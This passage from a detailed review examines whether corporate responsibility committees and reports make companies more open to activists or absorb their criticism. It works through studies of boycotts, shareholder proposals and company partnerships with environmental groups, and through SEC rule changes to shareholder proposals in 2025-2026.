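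Fear of such attacks limits which groups a company can recruit. Odziemkowska followed 118 environmental groups and the Fortune 500 companies over 25 years, recording both hostile and cooperative dealings. When radicals attacked a company, moderate groups did not step in as partners if the moderates and radicals had few ties to each other. Without those ties, the moderates had little chance of persuading the radicals and risked open conflict with them, so co-optation depends partly on whether moderates are willing to take part. This finding qualifies the expectation that moderates will step in because a company under attack needs a respectable partner, which is similar to an argument Baron and colleagues made about Staples.

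Jon Burchell and Joanne Cook, who study dialogue between companies and campaign groups, concluded in 2013 that there was pressure towards co-optation both when companies adopted activists' language and when activists took part in company processes. But they thought that campaign groups recognised the danger and found ways to keep disagreeing with companies while still working with them.

### Whether one partnership quietens other critics

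If co-optation spreads through a movement, a company that works with one group should face fewer attacks from the others. Odziemkowska tested this in a chapter written with McDonnell, who led the main study on the other side of this debate. They used a narrower dataset covering 110 environmental groups and 179 large US companies from 2002 to 2012. They identified 1,823 hostile and cooperative interactions from about 34,720 news articles and press releases. Protests, boycotts, lawsuits and shareholder proposals counted as attacks. A collaboration counted only if both sides committed resources to a common result, which ruled out donations and logo licensing.

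The simple average number of attacks on companies fell only a little, from 0.96 in the four years before a collaboration to 0.81 in the four years after it. The change varied widely between companies. Attacks on Coca-Cola by other environmental groups fell from four a year to one every two years after it began working with Greenpeace. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that worked with two conservation groups, saw no drop.

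The researchers then examined how a partnership might influence outsiders, including whether groups pass on favourable information through directors they share. They found no significant effect for collaborations in general, but they found one for collaborations between a single company and a single group. In those cases, the company could expect 0.20 fewer attacks from another group that had attacked it once in the previous year and shared a director with its partner.

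That estimate rests on the roughly 135 yearly pairings of company and group, out of nearly 132,000, that involved such a link. The thesis's summary statistics imply that none of the 135 produced an attack. At the average rate, that many pairings would produce only about half an attack, so a count of zero is weak evidence that shared directors made a difference.

The evidence better supports a second possibility, that a partner known for confrontation vouches for the company. Companies whose partner had attacked at least one company in the previous year faced an average of 0.62 attacks from other groups, compared with 1.38 for those whose partner had attacked none. This association remained after the researchers allowed for each company's environmental record and for permanent differences between companies, which makes it less likely that the gap arises only because confrontational groups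 choose better-behaved companies. A partner's respectability, which the researchers measured by how often it testified to Congress, made no significant difference.

Fewer attacks could still be good news if other groups were holding back because they expected the company to improve. To test this, Odziemkowska and McDonnell separated projects that aimed to improve the company's own operations from outward-facing ones, such as public education or a nature reserve on company land. A partner's confrontational record was associated with significantly fewer attacks only in the outward-facing projects. This result helps the sceptics most because it suggests that a company can face fewer attacks thanks to its partner's reputation, without working on the conduct that drew the criticism. But Odziemkowska and McDonnell did not measure whether the companies changed.

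*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024), the published version of the research, gives stronger evidence for the main result. It covers 136 groups and 600 US companies, and it addresses selection by using differences in willingness to collaborate that are unrelated to the level of conflict. Companies again faced less hostility when their partner was confrontational, and also when it was well connected and had reason to speak well of them. Criticism from others, including the media, also fell.

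An earlier study by McDonnell, published in 2016, found a larger effect from another kind of alliance. Companies that co-sponsored a campaign with activists faced 56% fewer attacks on average the following year. Such campaigns often concern someone else's conduct. In 2004, for example, Nordstrom and H&M joined PETA's boycott over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry, according to strategy+business. The activists gained powerful allies, and the companies may have gained some protection from demands about their own behaviour.

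Partnerships can also produce substantive results. Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) argue in *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* that companies respond to activists by investing in technology that addresses the activists' issue. *Friend or Foe*, a summary of the research, reports that companies activists had attacked over climate change applied for 7% more patents on the issue the following year, and that companies that collaborated with activists on it had 12% more novel patents than similar companies without such dealings. Patents don't show that a company cut its emissions, but they cost more than a press release, and a company that only wanted to quiet its critics would have little reason to pay for them.

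All of this evidence concerns partnerships with particular groups. A board committee or an annual report may lead to such partnerships, but a company can have either without them. The fall in attacks is therefore better evidence about dialogue programmes than about the two structures in the 2015 study.

### Whether experience with activists hardens a company

If companies learn to absorb criticism, they should become harder to influence as they deal with more of it. Colorado State University reported, in an article about its researcher Gideon Markman, that companies which had already engaged with activists and adapted their practices seemed more resistant to activists' influence. The underlying paper is *Toward a Theory of Activist-Driven Responsible Innovation*, by Waldron, Navis, Karam and Markman, in the *Journal of Management Studies*.

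But *What If Activists Target My Company?* (Waldron, Wetherbe and colleagues, 2024), a later account by the same researchers, reports the opposite, that companies were more likely to give way if their leaders had more experience with activists. Activists usually found the next campaign easier and needed fewer hostile claims to get results. The paper suggests that the company may have come to see some truth in the activists' case, or learned that changing costs less than resisting.

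Both accounts describe the same close reading of 683 communications from six campaigns. Four campaigns succeeded, including two against Home Depot, the US home improvement chain. It conceded to the Rainforest Action Network over old-growth wood and later to Friends of the Earth over garden products that harmed bees. The two that failed were Friends of the Earth's campaign against Ace Hardware and PETA's against Kentucky Fried Chicken.

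The researchers' account deserves more weight than Colorado State's summary, and the Home Depot cases fit it, but six campaigns are too few to settle the matter. Ace also differs from Home Depot in being a cooperative of independently owned shops, and according to both accounts, companies with dispersed decision-making are harder to move. The finding as Colorado State reported it should not count as evidence for the absorption view.

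### What would tell the two views apart

People who think structures make companies more receptive can accept much of the sceptics' case and still argue that a structure created for show can have real effects later. Meyer and Rowan's theory is consistent with this, because decoupling lasts only while people take the structure on trust, and activists have good reason not to. Selznick's example also supports the argument, since the agency could not absorb the farm interests without giving them influence.

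Sceptics can answer that companies in the 2015 study became more receptive without a significant improvement in outside ratings of their conduct. That is roughly what one would expect if the structures absorbed criticism, but the same result could occur if the ratings were too crude to detect the changes activists had won, or if those changes took longer to appear.

The size of the demands would be the most useful thing to measure. Suppose activists make ten demands for large emissions cuts and the company grants two. After a few years of dialogue, they make ten requests for better disclosure and it grants six. The concession rate has tripled, but the company now has to do less. Such a shift could have affected the 2015 results, because many of the proposals asked for a new or fuller report, which a company with reporting staff can produce with little extra work. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing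 Protest*, lists sidestepping among the ways companies respond to protest, along with acquiescence and compromise. A score based on whether shareholders withdrew their proposals can't reliably separate these responses.

Smaller demands alone would not prove co-optation. Activists may ask for less because the company has already made the larger changes, or because they think a modest request is a better first step. To test for co-optation, researchers would have to compare the demands with the company's conduct and with what the same groups were asking of similar companies without such a structure. The table lists this test and others.

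| What to measure | If structures make companies more receptive | If structures absorb criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Size of demands | Activists keep asking for as much, or ask for more as they win | Activists ask for less while the problem remains |
| Fulfilment of promises | The company carries out at least as large a share as before | The company agrees more often and carries out a smaller share |
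| Groups that win concessions | Hostile groups and groups without ties to the company also gain | Partners and moderate groups get most of the agreements |
| Conduct when attacks fall | Conduct improves first, or at the same time | Attacks fall and conduct stays the same |
| Company reports | Reports contain bad news that activists can use | Targets become vaguer and awkward figures disappear |

Researchers could do some of this with existing records. Shareholders put their demands in writing when they file proposals, so researchers could score how much they asked for in each one and compare that with what the company agreed to when the shareholders withdrew the proposal. Private dialogue leaves fewer records, and the groups involved may have agreed to keep its terms confidential.

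Researchers would also need to look beyond the company. *Engines of External Governance* (2026) describes how non-profit groups redirect their efforts when one route to influence closes. If the groups that stop protesting against a company start lobbying for a law that would bind it, the company faces fewer protests but has not absorbed the criticism.

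## The case that responsibility structures attract more campaigns

Some researchers expect companies with responsibility structures to face more campaigns. Activists choose their targets, and a company that has shown it cares about its image may be a good one. If the structures absorb criticism, these companies should instead face fewer campaigns.

A company might attract campaigns because it has a responsibility structure such as a committee, because it publicises its good works, or because it has conceded to activists before. Writers on the subject often merge these claims, which is easy to do with Nike because all three apply to it. But a company can create a committee that hardly anyone outside notices, and Nike conceded on timber three years before it had a committee. Most of the research examines announcements, past concessions or general ratings of responsibility, and very little examines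 the structures themselves.

### Cheap wins, public standards and outrage

A responsive company attracts activists because, if it agreed last time, it will probably agree again without a long fight, leaving the group money to spend elsewhere. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) calls this the "easy targets" argument. Home Depot, which gave way to one environmental group over wood and later to another over garden products, could be an example, although its size would have made it an attractive target anyway.

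A company that calls itself responsible sets a public standard that activists can hold it to. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, argue that a reputation for responsibility creates expectations, so conduct that doesn't fit them is more noticeable and does more damage. Journalists seem to react this way. *No News Is Good News*, a study of oil spills, found that the media were far more likely to report a spill if the company had a superior record of responsibility, and that their coverage was no gentler.

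These two reasons lead to different kinds of campaign. Activists looking for an easy win would ask for something modest and might never need to go public. Activists using a public standard would look for the widest gap between what the company says and what it does, and publicize it as widely as they could. A company could avoid much of the second kind of campaign by keeping its word, but this would not deter activists looking for an easy win.

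Activists also have a good reason to target a company that resists. Campaigns need supporters, and people are more likely to join a picket against a company that has refused to listen than against one that has offered a meeting. A group that mainly wants to build a movement or draw attention to an issue may prefer a company that will resist.

*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) presents a formal model of how activists choose between companies. When the companies are in different industries, activists tend to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation. Sensitivity explains why campaigners go after a consumer brand instead of the supplier that does the harm, as they did with Nike and its contractors. Activists might see a responsibility committee as a sign of this sensitivity, so having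 one could attract campaigns even if the company had never conceded anything. But the model also implies that a good reputation gives some protection, which is not what King and McDonnell found.

### Announcements and boycotts

King and McDonnell studied boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005. They asked whether responsibility gives a company a halo, so that activists and the public think well of it and leave it alone, or is a liability that makes it a more tempting target.

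The evidence favoured the liability hypothesis. Companies were more likely to face a boycott if they had a better reputation or had made more announcements about socially responsible activities in the previous six months, according to a review of the work that Sharon Gilad wrote in 2013 for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends recent scholarship.

Gilad did not find the result for reputation surprising, because a company's reputation mostly reflects its profits and commercial success, and activists get more publicity from attacking a well-known company. The result for announcements worried Gilad more, because it suggests that activists press responsible companies to improve further and leave irresponsible ones alone. But Gilad also saw a more reassuring explanation, which is that if announcements are a poor guide to conduct, activists may recognise this and boycott companies that talk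 about responsibility more than they practise it.

Timing is another problem, because activists often write letters and hold meetings before they call a boycott. A company may therefore expect a boycott and publicise its good works to try to prevent it. Boycotts can also lead to announcements. An earlier study by McDonnell and King, which McDonnell and colleagues cite, found that companies did more charitable and socially minded work after activists targeted them. A company boycotted several times would then have made plenty of announcements before each later boycott, even if the announcements had no effect on the activists.

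Even if announcements provoke boycotts, committees might not, because a company may mention a new committee only in a paragraph of the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting. A responsibility report is closer to an announcement, since the company publishes it to be read, but it may also contain the sort of bad news Nike admitted in 2001.

### Companies with a record of conceding

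In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King try to reconcile the easy-target argument with the outrage argument. They propose a U-shaped pattern in which activists are most likely to target the most receptive and the most resistant companies, and least likely to target neutral ones. They test this on 300 large companies over fifteen years.

The same three researchers had already published averages that showed this pattern in their 2015 study. They grouped their observations, each covering one company in one year, by whether the company's receptivity score was below, at or above zero.

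| Receptivity score | Observations | Social-issue proposals per year | Boycotts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero (resistant) | 304 | 1.46 | 0.22 |
| Zero (neutral) | 3,654 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Above zero (receptive) | 1,130 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Receptive companies received about twice as many proposals and nearly three times as many boycotts as neutral ones. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they are weak evidence of what activists were looking for.

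The companies differed in other ways that attract activists. Assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, a typical resistant company had about three times as many employees as a typical neutral one, and a typical receptive company more than twice as many. Both were also in the news more than neutral companies. If activists had simply targeted the most prominent companies, the pattern would have been much the same.

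The researchers' scoring method exaggerates it further. Many companies must have gone years before receiving their first social-issue proposal, and some may never have received one. Yet the three groups contain 5,088 of the 5,100 observations that come from following 300 companies for 17 years, so the researchers must have counted companies without any record as neutral. The neutral group therefore mixes companies that let proposals go to a vote with companies in which activists had shown no interest, and the second kind would lower the group's average whatever activists thought of neutrality.

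Heavily targeted companies also rarely score exactly zero. A company that receives ten proposals, agrees to one and lets the other nine go to a vote scores 0.01, which puts it in the receptive group although it has agreed to very little. A company that receives a single proposal and puts it to a vote scores zero. Receiving more proposals therefore makes a company more likely to leave the neutral group, and some of the U-shape may come from how the score is calculated.

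Comparing resistant companies with receptive ones avoids the problem of companies without a record, because every company in both groups had received at least one proposal. Resistant companies faced more than twice as many proposals and almost three times as many boycotts. Resistance may provoke activists, or companies may start to resist after receiving many proposals. Resistant companies were also still larger and more visible, which could also explain the difference.

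In a footnote, McDonnell and colleagues suggest that receptivity may have brought in more proposals. They saw signs that companies had begun excluding more proposals, and wondered whether companies that had opened up were now restricting access because so many shareholders had taken advantage of their openness. They did not test this, but if it happened, some of the resistant companies in the table could once have been receptive.

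Even a real U-shape would not mean that every responsibility structure attracts campaigns. A committee that moved a company from resistance to neutrality should reduce campaigns, and only a move from neutrality to receptivity should increase them. In the 2015 study, companies became only slightly more receptive after adopting a report or committee, so their better record of conceding probably attracted few extra campaigns, if any.

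### Ratings of responsibility

In *No good deed goes unpunished*, Acharya, Gras and Krause (2016) studied 841 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of US companies of various sizes. As a company's social performance rating improved, it received more shareholder proposals on social issues, and the effect was stronger for larger companies. The researchers conclude that the shareholders who file these proposals behave more like a social movement than like investors trying to discipline managers.

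The same researchers later studied 992 companies over eight years, looking separately at how a company treats the people it deals with most directly, such as employees and customers, and how it treats wider society. Each had its own effect on whether activists targeted the company, so an overall rating may hide these separate effects.

A single rating can also hide the fact that a company has many strengths and many concerns, which agencies usually list separately. Barnett, Dimitrov and Gao (2022) analysed the two separately in *The nail that sticks out* and found that both attracted proposals. They looked mainly at governance proposals, which concern how a company is run, for example how often shareholders elect its directors. A one-standard-deviation increase in strengths raised the chance of receiving at least one governance proposal by about 4 percentage points, and the same increase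 in concerns raised it by about 5. The results for social proposals were similar.

In the 2015 data, McDonnell and colleagues rated companies by subtracting concerns from strengths. That rating had almost no correlation with boycotts (−0.01) and a slightly negative one with proposals (−0.08). This may be because activists respond to strengths and concerns alike, in which case subtracting one from the other would cancel out much of the relationship. For example, a big company known for both its environmental programme and its pollution would look average.

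Some evidence suggests that activists mostly target companies that cause harm. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) examined 944 climate proposals to 343 US companies between 2009 and 2022. The targets were larger and more carbon-intensive than similar companies, and did less research and development. *Shareholder Resolutions* followed the companies in the 2003 S&P 500 for five years and found that poor social performance made a governance resolution more likely. It concluded that neither investor discipline nor social movement theory adequately explained how activists chose their targets.

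These findings don't necessarily contradict the liability hypothesis. An oil company may have both high emissions and a large sustainability department, and activists may target it for the emissions while quoting the department's promises. But the findings make it hard to argue that activists are ignoring the worst companies in favour of the most obliging ones.

Diaz-Rainey and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with any study that relies on ratings. From the year before a climate proposal to two years after it, the targets' environmental ratings rose by about 19% relative to similar companies, while their emissions fell by a statistically insignificant 1%. Campaigns can apparently improve a company's rating without changing its emissions much. If activists then return to the same company, a researcher will see a good rating followed by another campaign, even though the first campaign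 produced the rating.

### Investors who want less responsibility

Activist hedge funds, like social activists, notice a company's responsibility work. These funds buy shares in a company and press its managers to raise the share price, often by cutting costs. In *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (2020), DesJardine, Marti and Durand argue that the funds see responsibility work as a sign that managers are wasting shareholders' money.

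DesJardine and colleagues examined 506 campaigns between 2000 and 2016, according to the Rotterdam School of Management article *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR*. A company with an average responsibility score had a 3.04% chance of being a target. For a company with a very high score, two standard deviations above the average, the chance was 5.11%. One fund manager they interviewed described spending on corporate responsibility as "wasteful", and another talked about "cutting the fat".

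The effect was stronger in industries where responsibility work was less common, so standing out seems to matter here too. It was also stronger when a company was vague about its finances. DesJardine and colleagues think that investors without clear financial information use a company's responsibility work to judge whether its priorities differ from theirs. DesJardine, Shi and Marti (2023), in *The Corporate Opportunity Structure for Shareholder Activism*, extend the idea to the board, arguing that hedge funds exploit its demographic diversity.

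This is some of the clearest evidence that responsibility attracts campaigns, but they aren't the kind the argument is about, because a hedge fund that wants to close a sustainability programme isn't looking for an easy social concession or holding the company to its promises. The finding is more relevant to whether a responsibility structure lasts. In earlier research by two of the same authors, companies' social performance fell by nearly 25% within five years of a hedge fund targeting them. A company that became more open to social activists could therefore lose the staff and budget that made it so.

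### The evidence on committees, reports and officers

None of these studies tests whether creating a responsibility structure leads to more campaigns. The table sets out what each one compared.

| Study | What set companies apart | How activists targeted them | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and McDonnell | Recent announcements, and reputation | Boycotts | Announcements attract campaigns |
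| *Taking Aim* | Response to earlier activists | Activist challenges in general | A record of conceding, or of resisting, attracts campaigns |
| Acharya and colleagues | Rating for social performance | Social-issue proposals | None of the three directly, since a rating mixes conduct, policies and publicity |
| Barnett and colleagues | Separate ratings for strengths and concerns | Governance and social proposals | None of the three directly, for the same reason |
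| DesJardine and colleagues | Rating for responsibility | Hedge-fund campaigns | None of the three, since the funds want less responsibility work |

The closest to direct evidence on structures is a table of simple correlations in the 2015 study. Companies with a committee faced more boycotts and proposals, and so did companies with a responsibility report. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adjusting for company size and press coverage, using other correlations in the table, lowers them to about 0.17 and 0.16, so these two factors explain part of the relationship but not most of it.

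The relationship is real but weak, and causation could run in either direction. The same study found that companies were more likely to create a committee after facing more campaigns. Activists also tend to return to the same companies. Companies with committees would therefore face more campaigns than others even if activists never considered committees when choosing targets.

Having a responsibility officer is not even correlated with facing more campaigns. An officer might attract more approaches than a committee because activists have a named person to contact. But many of those approaches would be private letters and calls, which a count of boycotts and proposals would not include.

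The best evidence on a related arrangement, partnership with activists, points the other way. Odziemkowska and McDonnell found that companies which worked with a confrontational environmental group faced less hostility from other groups. This can be reconciled with the finding that announcements precede boycotts. Activists have good reason to doubt what a company announces about itself, whereas a partner known for attacking companies lends the company its credibility. A board committee probably falls between the two, depending on whether activists trust any of its members.

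Researchers could test the claim about structures with the matched pairs in the 2015 study, by checking whether companies that adopted a report or committee then received more proposals and boycotts than those that did not. The content of those campaigns would help to show why activists chose those companies. Activists looking for an easy win would ask for less than they asked of the matched companies, while those drawn by a company's public standard would quote its report in their demands.

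## Whether the structures cause the concessions

Suppose a company that shareholders have criticised for years appoints a chief executive who dislikes public fights. Within a year it has a responsibility committee, and its lawyers are settling proposals they used to challenge. The new chief executive caused both changes, and the company would have conceded just as much without the committee, but a researcher would see a committee followed by concessions.

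This is the selection view, and a new chief executive is only one way it could be true. Chu and colleagues found that companies were more likely to create a committee when socially conscious institutions owned more of their shares. These institutions also file proposals and negotiate their withdrawal, so a change in shareholders could lead to both the committee and the agreements. A change of strategy could do the same, for example if a company starts selling to consumers and has more to lose from bad publicity.

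If the selection view is right, activists gain nothing by provoking a company into creating a committee. They would do better to try to change who runs or owns the company.

### Which companies agree to investors' requests

Large investors often write to companies or meet their managers instead of filing proposals, and a few have let researchers study their records. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) examined 2,152 approaches that one institutional investor made to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded 18% of the time, on average a year and a half after first raising the issue. In one case, Greenpeace had already pressed a well-known technology company on the environment. The investor then approached the company three times before the company announced a plan to take back and recycle its products.

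*Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, by Barko, Cremers and Renneboog, supports the selection view more directly. It covers an activist investor's dealings with 660 companies worldwide from 2005 to 2014. The investor was more likely to succeed at companies that already had a good record on these issues. According to the published version, the investor mostly approached companies with poor records, so it seems to have done best with the better companies in a weak group.

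In Dimson and colleagues' data, the investor did better with companies that had a reputation to protect, were large enough to spread the cost of a change, and had room to improve. They did not find that a good record helped, and a company with an excellent record has little room to improve. In the published version of the paper, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) also report that investors succeeded more often on environmental and social issues when they worked together.

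Whether a company concedes also depends on the request. Bauer, Derwall and Tissen studied investors' private dealings with 2,465 companies between 2007 and 2020 in *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues*. They found that requests succeeded more often when they concerned issues that affected the company's finances.

These studies suggest that much of what determines a company's response is in place before the investor writes. Committees may still matter, because a company may owe its good record partly to its committee. To separate the effect of the committee from that of the record, researchers have to follow companies before and after they adopt a structure, as McDonnell and colleagues did in the 2015 study.

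### How the 2015 comparison works

Suppose company A scores 0.2 for receptivity the year before it creates a committee and 0.3 the year after. Company B never creates one, and its score falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over the same period. A gained 0.1 and B lost 0.1, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the committee's effect is 0.2. This estimate is correct only if A would also have lost 0.1 without the committee. Nobody can observe whether that is true, so the estimate's reliability depends on how good a stand-in B is for A.

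McDonnell and colleagues chose the comparison companies by propensity score matching, which pairs companies by their estimated chance of adopting a structure. But two companies can have the same estimated chance for different reasons. For example, one may be large but rarely in the news, while the other is smaller but often covered.

The factors behind these estimates do not include a new chief executive, a change of owners or a new strategy, which are the causes that the selection view proposes. The factors that were included also predicted adoption poorly. On a scale where 0 means the factors explain nothing and 1 means they predict perfectly, the model scored 0.20 for reports and 0.10 for committees. Adoption may have been largely a matter of chance, in which case the comparison is close to a fair experiment, or companies may have had reasons for adopting that the data don't contain.

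### Why the matched companies became less receptive

For reports and committees together, about 63% of the estimated effect (0.147 of 0.232) comes from a decline at the matched companies, so the case that the structures cause the concessions depends on why that decline happened.

The decline looks too steep to be part of a general trend toward hostility to activists that the structures protected adopters from. The average score across the whole study was 0.178, so a fall of 0.147 in two years would remove most of an average company's receptivity, and scores can't have kept falling at that rate for long. Among the companies matched with committee adopters, the fall was also small enough to be due to chance.

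The matched companies may have started with higher scores. A company that received one proposal and agreed to it scores 1, the maximum, and can only stay there or fall. If the matched group contained more such companies, its average would have tended to drop whatever the adopters did. The researchers report no significant difference between the two groups before adoption, but their estimate is extremely imprecise. For reports, it is compatible with adopters starting anywhere from about 1.5 points below the matched companies to 0.7 points above them, on a two-point scale. The model also gives each company its own baseline, which leaves very little of the difference between the groups to estimate. The manuscript does not give the two groups' average starting scores, which would have been more useful.

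The finding that receptive companies were no more likely to adopt the structures is also imprecise. For committees, the data are compatible with a fully receptive company having about two and a half times a neutral company's odds of adopting one.

Selection could also explain the decline. Managers facing repeated campaigns can try to conciliate the activists or fight them. Those who conciliate might create a committee and keep settling proposals, while those who fight would create no committee and start asking the SEC to exclude proposals. The matched companies had faced similar pressure without adopting a structure, so many of them may have chosen to fight. The study would then have measured the difference between the two strategies rather than the effect of having a committee.

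McDonnell and colleagues compared only one year before adoption with the years after it, although their data began in 1993 and many companies adopted a structure much later. Checking earlier years would help, because if adopters and matched companies were already diverging several years before adoption, the structure can't have started the divergence.

The size of the decline is also somewhat uncertain. According to the manuscript's text, the models control for differences between calendar years, but the tables list only controls for differences between companies. If the models do control for calendar years, the separate estimates of a 0.147 fall at the matched companies and a 0.085 rise at the adopters are less reliable, but the 0.232 gap between the groups is not affected.

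### Old scores and wide margins

The researchers reused a company's last score in years without a proposal, so some of the scores counted as before or after adoption are based on decisions made much earlier.

Carrying a company's last score forward through years without proposals makes the effect look more lasting than it may be. A company that publishes its first report in 2002, agrees to a proposal in 2003 and receives no more until 2007 would score 1 in every year from 2003 to 2006, so the four-year follow-up would count a single decision as lasting openness. The researchers say their results held when they treated the years without proposals differently, but they give no figures and don't say whether they checked the later follow-ups.

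The timing of the score is another problem, because the manuscript describes it as covering the proposals a company received "in the prior year". If that is literally true, the score for the year after adoption reflects how the company treated proposals in the year of adoption, perhaps before the new committee had met. The follow-ups at two to four years avoid this problem, but they are the most exposed to old scores.

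The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of reports and committees together runs from about 0.08 to 0.39 one year after adoption, and from almost zero to 0.42 after four years. For committees alone, it runs from almost zero to 0.52. The true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the published estimate.

The researchers may have underestimated the effect because of how they chose the comparison companies. They matched adopters with companies that did not adopt the same structure in the same year, but nothing in the manuscript shows that these companies never adopted it. Some may have done so during the next four years, and a company paired with a report adopter may already have had a committee. If structures do make companies more receptive, this would have narrowed the gap between adopters and their matches.

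### Whether campaigns lead to the structures

The other half of the argument, that campaigns lead companies to adopt structures, also has weaknesses. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Three estimates that the manuscript marks as significant fall short of this. The main one, for the effect of all campaigns on reports, is 0.151 with a standard error of 0.080, a ratio of 1.89. The other two come from the model that analyses both structures together, where the ratio is 1.94 for the effect of proposals on reports and 1.68 for the effect of boycotts on committees.

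All three pass only if one assumes the direction of the effect in advance, and the manuscript doesn't state that assumption. The effect of all campaigns on committees passes the ordinary test, with a ratio of 2.20. These figures come from the version that the *American Sociological Review* accepted in January 2015, and the journal may have corrected the tables before printing them.

McDonnell and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that something else caused both the campaigns and the structures. They used instruments, which are factors that change how many campaigns a company faces and affect whether it adopts a structure only through those campaigns. The waves of identical proposals described by Flammer and colleagues are a good example.

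The instruments in the 2015 study are much weaker. Two of the three are earlier counts of boycotts and proposals, and the third is a rating agency's count of human rights concerns. Whatever made a company a target in the past, such as a dirty factory or a nervous board, probably remains. The study's own theory is also that companies adopt structures after years of repeated campaigns, so earlier campaigns should influence adoption directly, which a valid instrument must not do. A statistical test found no sign of bias, but that test is only as reliable as the instruments. Even if they were valid, the instruments concern only why companies adopted structures, so they can't help show that the structures led to concessions.

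### How far the researchers' defences reach

When McDonnell and colleagues repeated the comparison with an outside agency's ratings of social conduct, they found no significant difference.

This counts against a general change in attitude at the company. But managers can decide to stop fighting shareholders without changing anything that an agency rates. The agency also had no ratings for 1,378 of the roughly 5,100 yearly observations, or about 27%, and the researchers filled the gaps with predictions from the other data. If they used the same predictions in this check, a change at the companies without ratings would have been hard to detect.

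The effect also lasted four years, but a chief executive who prefers to settle may stay that long, and so may an investor.

A report can itself be the concession if shareholders ask for one and withdraw the proposal when the company agrees. The researchers found only three possible cases, and excluding them barely changed the results on adoption. But this check doesn't cover later proposals for a fuller report.

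The defences rule out the simplest versions of the selection view, but not the version in which managers choose whether to conciliate activists or fight them. That version explains the matched companies' decline at least as well as the structures do. The 2015 study is therefore reasonable evidence that having a report or committee predicts how a company will treat activists, but much weaker evidence that creating one changes that treatment.

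### What a withdrawn proposal is worth

Even a perfect comparison would depend on what the receptivity score measures, and shareholders may withdraw a proposal in return for very little. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), whose archive supplied the proposals for the 2015 study, reported in *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2026* (2026) that its members filed 436 proposals in that year's season and reached 58 withdrawal agreements. That total counts every agreement equally, though some may have changed how a company operates and others may have only added a page to a report.

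Withdrawals can also rise when shareholders are in a weaker position. Proxy Preview (2026), an annual guide to proposals on environmental, social and related governance issues, reports that shareholders had withdrawn 22% of these proposals by mid-March 2026, the same share as in 2025 but up from 7.7% at a similar point in 2024. Companies are unlikely to have become three times as receptive within a year. *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) mentions an earlier change in SEC guidance that let companies exclude more environmental and social proposals. A shareholder who expects to lose the right to a vote has good reason to accept a modest offer and withdraw. The score would count that withdrawal as greater receptivity, even though the company had only become harder to pressure.

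The score also misses agreements that companies reach before shareholders file a proposal. Proxy Preview counted 184 proposals by mid-March 2026, down from 355 a year earlier, and attributes the drop mainly to companies reaching agreements through direct talks. If so, some of the most receptive companies would keep an old score or have none. But the change in SEC guidance may also have discouraged shareholders from filing.

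### What has changed since 2009

Responsibility reports have become normal among large US companies since the period the study covers. McDonnell and colleagues expected that as structures spread, companies would begin to adopt them because they anticipated trouble or were imitating others. Publishing a report because competitors do may have a different effect from publishing one after a campaign. Researchers would also struggle to find matched companies today, because a large company without a report is now unusual in other ways.

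The SEC's records were useful because its staff considered companies' reasons for wanting to exclude proposals. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) confirms that the staff stopped doing so for the season from October 2025 to September 2026, except for proposals that might be improper under state law, and no company made a request on that ground. For other proposals, if a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff would reply that they did not object, based on that declaration alone.

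On August 14, 2026, SEC staff stopped replying altogether to companies seeking to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies must still file a notice explaining why they are excluding a proposal at least 80 days before they file the final documents for the annual meeting (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A month later, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which would leave such proposals to state law and companies' governing documents.

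Holt and colleagues, who work for the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis, found that companies filed 48.5% fewer exclusion notices for meetings up to the end of June 2026 than in the same period of 2025, even though nobody was checking exclusions any more. The number of proposals that went to a vote fell by only about 12%. Holt and colleagues think companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without the SEC's backing because shareholders might sue, and Keel and colleagues count six that did.

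Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season* (2026) summarises a report which found that shareholders had filed about 20% fewer proposals than in 2025 and that companies had excluded a similar proportion of them. These findings do not show that companies had become more open. Companies also seem to have chosen which shareholders to oppose, as the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who files many proposals, nearly doubled. An exclusion notice now partly reflects whether the company expects to be sued, as well as its attitude to activists.

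In 2026, for example, the US retail chain BJ's Wholesale Club tried to keep a deforestation proposal by New York State's pension fund off its ballot. The fund sued, and a federal court ordered the company to include the proposal. BJ's also tried to exclude a greenhouse gas proposal by Trillium Asset Management, but relented when Trillium threatened to bring that proposal and several others to the meeting by another route. Both investors then withdrew their proposals. If BJ's received no other social-issue proposals that year, its receptivity score would depend entirely on which of these events a researcher counted.

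| What the researcher counts | Agreements | Challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the withdrawals | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the attempts to exclude | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Even before 2025, a company could both challenge a proposal and settle it. But such mixed cases are probably more common now, because lawsuits and private settlements resolve more of the disputes that SEC staff used to resolve. Researchers therefore can't extend the old score to recent years and treat any change in it as a change in companies' attitudes.

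### Better tests

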